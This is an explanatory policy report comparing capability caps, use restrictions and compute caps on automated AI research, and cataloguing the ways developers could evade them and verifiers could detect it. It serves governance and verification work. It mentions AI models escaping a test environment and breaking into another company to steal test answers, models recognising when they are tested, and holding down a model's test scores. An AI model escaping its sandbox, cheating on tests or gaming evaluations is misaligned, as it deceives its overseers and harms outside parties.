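# How limits on automated AI research could be evaded: capability caps, use restrictions and compute caps compared

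## The three limits and the research they are meant to slow

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and judge results in order to improve AI systems. AI companies already use their own models for much of this work. A better model can help its makers build the next one sooner, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Governments, companies and outside researchers are discussing how to slow this loop, and their proposals are of three kinds. A capability cap forbids developers to build models above a stated level of ability, or to use such models for AI research. A use restriction forbids them to use models of any ability for stated purposes, here AI research. A compute cap limits the computing power that developers may put into a single training run or into AI research as a whole.

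The verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether a rival state, an international body or an appointed auditor. The three limits differ considerably in what a cheating developer would have to hide from the verifier, and these differences start with how developers make a model.

### How developers build and improve a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the model produces an output, a second calculation measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats these steps over an enormous body of text or practice problems. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, without changing its parameters, as when a customer asks a chatbot a question. Developers usually divide training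 into pre-training, which gives the model its general abilities, and post-training, which adapts it afterwards, for instance by rewarding good solutions to programming tasks.

Training and inference both consist of arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP used in it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. To add up the capacity of different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15. That is a peak figure, and real workloads reach only part of it.

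AI research is largely a search for better ways to train models. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way of choosing practice problems, writes code to try it, runs it on a small model, and then drops the idea or tries it at a larger size, depending on the results. The ideas that survive go into the large training run that produces the next product. That run gets most of the public attention, but felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power that goes into research and development. The rest goes to earlier work, including the small experiments that matter for progress.

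Models now do part of this work. When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that early versions had helped its team improve the training of later ones, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 showing that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code entering the company's codebase. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

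All of this help runs on inference. A company with ten thousand copies of a model writing experiment code is using inference for research, so a verifier cannot count only training as research and assume that all inference serves customers.

### Why limits are under discussion

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief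 scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a tally from that evening showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's. The signatories were therefore a small and rather senior minority, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. It helped that OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

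The signatories did not specify which tools they wanted. Four months later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still wrote that the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". Some of the answers have since become concrete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation, but rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Congress has not passed any such limits. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, with a possible change once Democrats take over both chambers in January. For now, the limits exist as drafts, bills and companies' promises about their own conduct.

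### Compute caps

To make the numbers in these drafts easier to judge, this report applies them to an invented company, the reference developer, which has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to the verifier. At peak speed, its chips together perform about 10^21 operations per second.

Scher and colleagues propose a compute cap on each training run. Their draft treaty bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report its plans beforehand, open its training code and data to inspection, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which is capped at 10^23. This ceiling is lower because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.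 Nobody could stop people from using those models, but a treaty could still stop them from modifying the models heavily. Inspectors would count both the operations the chips performed and the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, then use the higher total, so that developers cannot lower a run's count by changing the number format.

At peak speed, the reference developer's whole fleet would pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold in ten seconds and the 10^24 threshold in about seventeen minutes. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper threshold a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which leaves some room for better algorithms. A cap this low would stop frontier development, and the draft separately bans research into better algorithms, whether by humans or AI systems. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in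 a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about a week at peak speed to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

A compute cap can also divide all of a company's computing power by purpose. The best-known numbers in the debate come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026 as a set of tentative ideas after "the better part of a week" of brainstorming. A frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That leaves about 5% for capability research, meaning the experiments, training runs and AI labour that make models more able. The reference developer would have 700,000 H100-equivalents serving customers, 250,000 on published safety work and 50,000 for capability research.

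The customer share keeps revenue coming in while limiting the compute left for research, and the proposal has rules against relabelling customer compute as research compute or the reverse. Most research mixes safety and capability, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell them apart from outside. For the safety share, auditors would therefore check whether the company has published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used that quarter of its machines for capability research would bear the full cost and give its competitors the findings. The group would start the safety floor at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it leaked into capability work, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. Its projections assume that the safety quarter is worth another 5% of capability research, which would put the reference developer's effective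 research budget nearer 100,000 H100-equivalents than 50,000.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, includes illustrative company accounts in which 64% of all computing power goes to capability research. If the reference developer starts at that share, the August split would cut its computing power for capability research from 640,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000, a reduction of more than 90%. Larsen and Dean propose a looser cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that, starting in January 2027, it would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast self-improvement) by a year, which they say is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports on a new bill that would impose a similar kind of cap. It would limit the share of computing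 power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, and a state office would adjust the limit every quarter.

A cap on total research computing can still allow large individual runs. The 50,000 H100-equivalents that the August split leaves for research could complete a 10^24 run in under six hours at peak, so a company that complied fully with the split could break the draft treaty's limit several times a day. A cap on single runs alone would let a company run as many smaller experiments as its chips allow. This is why felipecalerof wants a hard cap on total research computing, with a tax below it, and keeps a limit on individual runs only as a backstop against evasion.

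### Capability caps, and the nine-month rule

A pure capability cap is a simple rule that forbids building any model above a set level of capability. Scher and colleagues would have preferred one, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. They used computing power as a proxy instead because an inspector can measure it in advance. Under a pure capability cap, a developer may learn that it has broken the rule only after it has trained the model.

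The AI Futures Project offers a way around this by restricting the use of models instead of their development. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A more complicated variant replaces the date with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of how capable a model is.

Suppose the reference developer finishes a new model at the start of every January, April, July and October. On 1 November, its customers can already use the October model, but its researchers may use only the January model and older ones. The AI Futures Project considers this three-generation lag an advantage because the public can use each model before that model helps build a successor. The lag also delays the point at which a model able to sabotage research is in a position to do so.

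The nine-month rule combines a capability cap with a use restriction. The date acts as a capability cap because older models are normally weaker. Under the use restriction, the company may build the October model, sell it and let it handle the payroll, but may not let it write training code. A verifier therefore has to establish both which model is running and what it is doing. Company records can show a model's age, though further training complicates this. The AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to look at a model's activity and judge whether it amounts to AI research. It thinks this "seems doable with some iteration" but has not established that it is.

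Using age as a stand-in for ability also means that the ceiling moves. Each quarter the reference developer's researchers get a better model, and the permitted level stays nine months behind the frontier. If progress is slow, the gap in ability is small and the rule is little burden, but the gap is large if AI has begun to improve itself quickly. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, since people who doubt that AI progress will accelerate have little reason to object. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) call a moving ceiling a lag, and distinguish it from a freeze, which fixes a capability level above which no model may do AI research. They also distinguish rules that bind only the company's own staff from rules that also bind its customers. On balance they rate compute caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and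 would combine the two if politics allowed.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. For legislation, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Only the longer waits would keep researchers on models behind the frontier for most of the year. On the schedule above, counting from the end of training, a 14-day wait would let researchers use the October model to develop its successor by the middle of October. A 90-day wait would keep them on the July model until the end of December.

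### Use restrictions

The AI Futures Project's range ends with a complete ban on AI assistance in AI research. The ban applies to weak and strong models alike, and it requires no measurement of ability and no dates. The reference developer could still use all 1,000,000 H100-equivalents for research and train a model of any size, provided that people had the ideas, wrote the code and read the results. Human researchers made most of the progress of the early 2020s this way, with far fewer chips. The ban would therefore slow research to roughly human speed, but no further.

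If models write most of a company's code, a ban would also take away the ordinary tools of nearly every engineer on the research side. This is presumably why the AI Futures Project describes the nine-month rule as the more sustainable policy.

"Assistance" is hard to define because researchers study models, so AI laboratories will run them even under a ban. A model that answers a thousand test questions so that a researcher can measure its ability is the object of an experiment, while one that writes the test, or decides from the scores which experiment to run next, is doing research. Drafters would have to settle the cases in between one by one, such as a model that grades another model's answers during training. Every exception also gives the verifier another boundary to check. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them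 if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

### Three rules for the reference developer

Each limit can now take the form of a single sentence about the reference developer.

- Capability rule: the developer may use for AI research only models whose tested ability is no higher than that of the best model it had finished training nine months earlier.
- Use rule: the developer may not use any AI model, whatever its ability, to do or assist AI research.
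- Compute rule: the developer may spend on capability research no more than 5% of its computing power, or 50,000 H100-equivalents on average over a month.

The capability rule takes its ceiling from the nine-month proposal but defines it as a level of ability, which elifland and romeo also allow. The rule therefore depends on tests, and a newer model is acceptable if it performs no better than the old one. Because the rule is still partly a use restriction, a developer can evade it in two ways, by making an acceptable model stronger than its test results indicate or by disguising the research that a stronger model does. A permitted model is one that the rules allow its holder to possess and run. The capability rule permits the October model for customers but forbids it for research, on the same chips and possibly in the same building.

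The use restriction covers models that do research, but not models that researchers are only testing. The compute cap counts all compute used for capability research, including inference by any model that helps with it, but does not limit the size of individual training runs. Where an example needs a threshold, this report can use the 10^24 FLOP figure from the draft treaty.

A verifier would need an account of the developer's chips to check any of the three limits, even though only the compute cap mentions chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a developer could evade nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research by doing the forbidden work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors. The reference developer's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents include only the chips it has declared.

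## What counts as evasion, and what counts as a trace

The obvious way to get around a limit is to use undeclared chips, but a company can also do it with every chip declared, sometimes without breaking any rule. Calling all of this "evasion" is a problem because a verifier that is good at finding secret warehouses may be unable to detect a misleading line in a budget.

### Four ways for a limit to fail

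Concealment is doing the forbidden thing and hiding it. Suppose the reference developer has the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the compute rule allows, and runs capability experiments on another 20,000 in a rented warehouse, which it leaves out of its declaration. Anyone who saw the warehouse would agree that the company had cheated, so the verifier's only problem is finding it. The company could also hide a violation inside a declared building. Under the capability rule, it might let the October model write training code but record the January model in the logs.

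Reclassification means doing forbidden work openly under another name. The company runs the same experiments on 20,000 of its declared chips, in a building that inspectors visit, and enters them in its accounts as quality testing for customers. The verifier can see the machines but has to show that the work is misclassified. A company can even describe the work truthfully and count on nobody comparing the description with the rule, so the verifier has to check both what the chips did and whether the rule allowed it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these honest but non-compliant declarations as a separate problem from false ones.

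Substitution means reaching the same result by a route the rule does not cover. The capability rule lets researchers use the January model, so the company runs a hundred copies instead of ten and has them check one another's work until the output is about as good as the October model's. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) points out that extra computing at inference can add capabilities without a new training run.

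A case from arms control is less clear. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy certain missiles, including the Soviet SS-23. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its own SS-23s, and the US government learned for the first time that East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them. None of the three was a party to the treaty, so it was open to dispute whether the Soviet Union had violated it. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) cites the episode as an example of obligations that seem clear to negotiators but turn out not to be.

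A limit erodes when it loses force without anyone breaking it. If the reference developer buys another million H100-equivalents in the ordinary course of business, the 5% that the compute rule allows for capability research doubles to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cap set at a fixed number would also erode, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a policy stops working as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

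Only concealment and reclassification are violations. After substitution or erosion, an honest verifier could report full compliance while research kept speeding up, and the remedy would be to redraft the rule or change its numerical limit. Daley similarly distinguishes a secret cluster, which is a detection problem, from a training run spread across several firms, which is a problem of accounting and attribution, and from better algorithms, which change how much capability a given amount of computing produces.

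A state that openly ignores limits on AI training is not evading them. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty's methods for detecting covert violations would not prevent open ones.

### Kinds of evidence

Physical traces are material evidence, such as chips, buildings, power, heat and shipments. Baker and colleagues compared the resources that AI development uses and concluded that chips are the best resource to account for, because they are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space. Datasets and algorithms have a small physical footprint, while electricity has a large one but many other uses.

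Counting chips also lets a verifier put an upper limit on the work it has missed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains that a company can easily show what a given team is doing but can hardly prove that no other team exists. A chip count helps because the supply of chips is finite. If the verifier has accounted for everything that 970,000 of the reference developer's 1 million declared H100-equivalents did last month, hidden work on the declared chips cannot have used more than the other 30,000. This limit does not cover undeclared chips, such as those in the warehouse.

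Some AI research needs so few chips that it is hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier also needs larger tests, which are easier to find.

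Physical traces show little about purpose. Satellite images of the building with the mislabelled experiments would look the same whatever heading the accountants used. A verifier needs records to establish purpose: logs, accounts, contracts, code and network traffic. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so forbidden research tends to leave a paper trail as well. But the suspect usually makes these records, which weakens them as evidence. Scher mentions one partial remedy, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code that auditors can examine later.

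Sales records can also show who owns chips without showing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner.

Rivals also have reason to steal good records. Daley warns that even a series of bare compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better tools. Companies and states will therefore resist handing over the records that would settle the question of purpose.

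A cheater has the least control over evidence that comes from people, such as staff who report a violation, informants, and anyone whose hiring or pay looks odd. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The likely witnesses depend on the evasion. The warehouse would need builders, guards, chip suppliers and someone in finance to pay the rent, many of whom have no stake in AI research. The witnesses to the mislabelled experiments would mostly be researchers and the managers who gave the order.

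A state or company that suspects a leak can watch its employees' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring it to send relevant staff, in turn, to an office that the verifier secures. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer cannot tell who talked. Baker and colleagues are less sure that this would work against a small, loyal and well-vetted group.

A gain in model ability is unexplained when it is larger than the developer's permitted research can account for. If the reference developer's next model improved as much as its models did in the years when research took 64% of its computing power, the verifier would have reason to ask how. Such a gain might be the only outward sign of substitution or erosion, since neither breaks a rule. But it is weak evidence. Scher notes that the verifier needs access to the model, that nobody can predict well how much ability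 a given input should yield, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Scher would use a surprising score only as grounds for an investigation.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, asks how governments could check a ban on AI research, leaving open which research the ban should cover. He considers three kinds of violator. The first is a covert state project with excellent security and perhaps its own secret data centres, which the verifier may not suspect exists. The second is established organisations such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which are highly competent but known to the verifier and generally law-abiding. The third is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who would probably make progress slowly, if at all, unless they found a new approach to AI.

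The catalogue has 28 mechanisms in four groups. Scher ranks them within each group by an informal weighing of costs and benefits.

| Target | Number | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted review of their code | Controlled work environments |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for novel methods | Chips that run only approved models |
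| Spread of dangerous models and know-how | 3 | Preventing the development of models able to do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secure |

Five of the 28, including the whole last group, are not verification in the usual sense. For example, a head of state's speech telling officials to report secret projects yields no evidence by itself but makes such projects a little less likely.

Most of the methods for detecting covert projects are old-fashioned. For whistleblowers, Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for the informant's family. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviewing researchers, since it gives inspectors the right to question a facility's staff. It also lets states demand short-notice inspections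 that the inspected state cannot refuse, though no state has ever done so. Polygraphs are a poor screening tool, but Scher includes them because even an unreliable signal can prompt a closer look.

The mechanisms for declared organisations work better against reclassification. One requires companies to register their research plans in advance. If a company then runs a forbidden experiment, either the verifier misjudged the plan or the company bypassed the registry, and a bypass is hard to pass off as a misunderstanding. Scher also lists attestations, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign that no forbidden research is under way, but admits that these would not stop a highly competent adversary. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to be sure it had read everything.

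Reviewing training runs on declared chips can expose research done on hidden ones. A covert project could invent a better training method on a small secret cluster, but might want a large, monitored cluster to use it at scale. Inspectors who review the code of every large run could then notice a method that nobody had published or declared. Scher and colleagues' draft treats such a method as evidence of forbidden research. A developer with enough hidden chips can escape this check by using them for both the research and the training.

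Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. They can run both the experiments and the models that think up the experiments and write the code. While AI research still needs human experts, the verifier can watch those people, and Scher puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Once models can do the work, a cheater needs only computing power and no longer has staff who might talk. So a limit on automated research is easier to police before the automation has succeeded.

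### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier's performance is measured by the share of violations it detects, the share of innocent parties it wrongly flags, and how early it detects a violation.

A regime's detection rate is close to that of its weakest check, as Baker and colleagues explain, because a rational cheater looks for the weakest one. Suppose the verifier would catch 95% of attempts to misuse declared chips but only 20% of hidden clusters. A rational company that wanted to cheat would use a hidden cluster and face a 20% risk of being caught. Better monitoring of declared chips would not raise that risk.

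When few parties cheat, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a verifier screens 1,000 research teams, 10 of which are breaking the rule, with a test that flags 95% of cheating teams and 5% of honest ones. On average, the test would flag 9.5 of the 10 cheating teams and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones, so roughly five out of six flags would be false.

Catching more cheats would barely help. If a test caught every cheat but still had a 5% false alarm rate, only about 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that figure to about 66%. Repeated testing would flag more honest teams. If the verifier ran the original test every month, and each month's errors were independent, about 46% of honest teams would be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

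The verifier should therefore check flagged teams again with a different kind of evidence. If the 59 flagged teams take a second test with the same error rates, about 9 cheats and 2.5 honest teams will be flagged again, so 78% of the remaining flags will be correct. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two programs reading the same falsified log would both miss the cheat, but an interview might catch it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then move to more intrusive checks, and demand that the company switch off its clusters only in extreme cases. Because a first flag has only a 16% chance of being right, a shutdown at that point would usually punish an honest company.

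Arms controllers have thought about timing longer than any other measure. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes a definition of effective verification from Paul Nitze, who negotiated the INF Treaty for the United States: the verifier must be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. In a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass concluded from almost forty years of arms control that only a standard of this kind is workable. Under this standard, the verifier can overlook small violations, but discovering a significant one too late is nearly useless.

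Suppose auditors visit the reference developer every 90 days, and the day after a visit the company moves 100,000 H100-equivalents from customer work to forbidden research. At peak speed, those chips would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations before the next visit, nearly 800 times the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. Even if the auditors were certain to detect the overrun, they might do so too late. Daley writes that a regime which finds a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Late detection is harder to remedy for research than for missiles, which can be destroyed while inspectors watch, because researchers cannot be made to forget what they learned.

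Harack and colleagues add that a verifier wants to check quickly, while the party under inspection may prefer to hand over its records late, once its secrets are out of date.

### Three inspections or seven

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. Somebody therefore has to decide how much doubt to accept, and the talks on a nuclear test ban show who decides.

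In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so each side would need to inspect some suspicious sites on the other's territory. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government chose its number by judgement rather than seismological calculation, weighing how much doubt it could accept against what foreign inspectors might learn, which especially concerned the Soviets. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

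Part of the continuing argument over underground tests concerned a real method of evasion, in which a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work, because it depended on the geology, the construction work, and the other traces that the digging and the blast would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the method was and what would happen to a state that got caught. Krass observed that disputes over verification often conceal a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

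The draft AI treaty already contains a choice like the one made in 1963. It requires monitoring only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, although about half of the innovations in Barnett's study took fewer than 8. The choice is to let some forbidden research go undetected in return for a limit that inspectors have some hope of enforcing.

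## Fine-tuning, added tools and weak test results: exceeding a capability cap with a permitted model

A capability cap depends on testing. Testers run a model on a set of tasks, with particular instructions and software and for a limited time, and record the share it solves. The model's holder can keep working with it for months afterwards and may get much better results. Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". If the holder puts more effort into elicitation than the testers did, the model in use will be more capable than the one they approved.

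The capability rule gives the reference developer a reason to exploit this gap. On 1 November its researchers may use any model that tests no better than the January model. The company could improve the January model after its test. That would be a violation if the rule required a new test after every change, and substitution if it did not. The company could also hold the October model's test score down to the January level, which is concealment.

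### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples chosen for a purpose. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in supervised fine-tuning, the examples show what a good response looks like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has published a detailed measurement of how much reinforcement learning can improve a programming model. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which anyone can download from its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these the model had to make a specific change to an existing software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce a result in a command-line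 environment. It attempted each task eight times. Hidden tests scored each attempt by the share of requirements it met, or gave it zero if it broke something that had worked before. One pass through the tasks, on 64 Nvidia H200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, raised the model's scores on all six programming benchmarks they tried.

| Benchmark | What the tasks ask for | Solved before | Solved after |
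| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in existing software | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding new features to existing software | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

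Surge has a commercial interest in this result, and some of the numbers are small, such as the gain on SWE-Marathon of four more tasks out of 20. But none of the training tasks overlapped with the benchmarks, and four of the benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its tasks. The pooled improvement is also far too large to be chance.

A little training could help so much because the model had been failing narrowly. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to complete the tasks. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes behaviour already within a model's reach more reliable, from creation, which extends what the model can reach. A test that counts only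 finished tasks gives no credit for near misses, so it can badly understate the abilities of a model that needs only elicitation.

The settings that Mehta and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of the compute their run used. It involved 13,824 attempts of at most 262,144 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or at most 3.6 billion tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it. Kimi K2.7 Code has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which gives about 10^21 FLOP for the run. The rule of thumb leaves out the extra work of handling very long texts, which could multiply the figure several times, though most attempts were presumably shorter than the maximum. Training DeepSeek-V3, a similar kind of model, took about 3,000 times as much compute as this estimate.

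A run of 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the size at which the draft treaty begins to require notice and approval, and a hundredth of what the draft allows for further training of older models. The treaty would require 64 chips to be kept in a monitored facility, so inspectors would know about the chips, but nobody would have to report this run. For a cheater, getting the training tasks is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation. Surge needed 1,700 tasks with carefully written hidden tests, and a company that buys or commissions such material leaves contracts and invoices.

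An auditor who searched the training material for programming tasks could still miss training that improves programming ability. Mehta and colleagues cite their own group's earlier work, in which a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after training on office tasks that included no software engineering. A company could therefore improve a model's programming ability somewhat with material that seemed meant for training an office assistant.

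The verifier could instead compare the model's digital fingerprint with that of the file the testers approved. Fine-tuning that changes the parameters in the file would also change its fingerprint. However, Surge left the original file unaltered and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, which the computer loads alongside the model. The fingerprint would still match, so the verifier would catch the change only by checking everything the chips had loaded.

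### Agent software, longer runs and repeated runs

Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, is the program around a model that lets it open files, run commands, read the results and try again. Improving this software requires no training and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model would pass even a perfect fingerprint check. The verifier would have to review the company's ordinary code to find the improvement.

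Added tools could matter a good deal on older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, scored 52.8% on a set of real software problems with minimal agent software and 63.2% with added tools, though the comparison was not perfectly controlled. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites practitioners' reports of swings of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

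More recent and better controlled measurements find that the agent program matters less. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of an elaborate program over a minimal one on SWE-Bench Pro shrinks from 6.00 to 2.67 points as Qwen models improve, though not all other model families follow this pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling with three agent programs each. Across 642 tasks, the choice of program explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and differences between tasks 32%. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed with the program, but Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one of them.

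METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's own simple agent software made models look weaker than they were in commercial products, as sceptics had suggested. It used Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and neither product did significantly better than METR's software. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Code came out ahead half the time, as expected if the two programs were equally good, and Codex only 14.5% of the time.

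General-purpose agent software is therefore a weak way to exceed a cap, and it is probably getting weaker. However, these measurements all cover programming and similar tasks, and a laboratory's private software for launching experiments and comparing results might help a model more with AI research. A verifier can account for this fairly easily by testing the model in the laboratory's software as well as the verifier's own.

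Letting a model work longer does not reliably help either. METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed attempt was 1.6 to 2 times as long as the median successful one, so models that get stuck tend not to recover.

Repeated attempts can help more. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task, 20 independent attempts would give it a 64% chance of solving it at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A person or program also has to recognise the correct answer. A thorough set of tests can do this for software, but there is usually no equivalent check for a choice between two research directions. Repetition therefore helps someone evading a cap most with the coding side of AI research.

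Repetition also uses compute on every task, whereas fine-tuning uses it once. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports between 1.3 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task, depending on the model and the program. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, three million tokens take at most 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so about 5,000 attempts would use as much compute as Surge's training run. A company that used repetition on all of its research would soon run far more inference than before. The compute rule would limit this, but the capability rule would not, since every copy of the model is permitted.

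### Removed abilities and openly released models

A developer could try to comply with a cap by removing an ability from a model. It could filter AI research material out of the training data, train the finished model to forget that material (unlearning), or train it to refuse AI research tasks. Scher considers all three as ways to prepare models for approval under a scheme in which monitored chips would run only approved models, and finds that none is robust at present. He also notes that digital locks on films and software, the nearest precedent for chips that accept only approved files, have a poor record.

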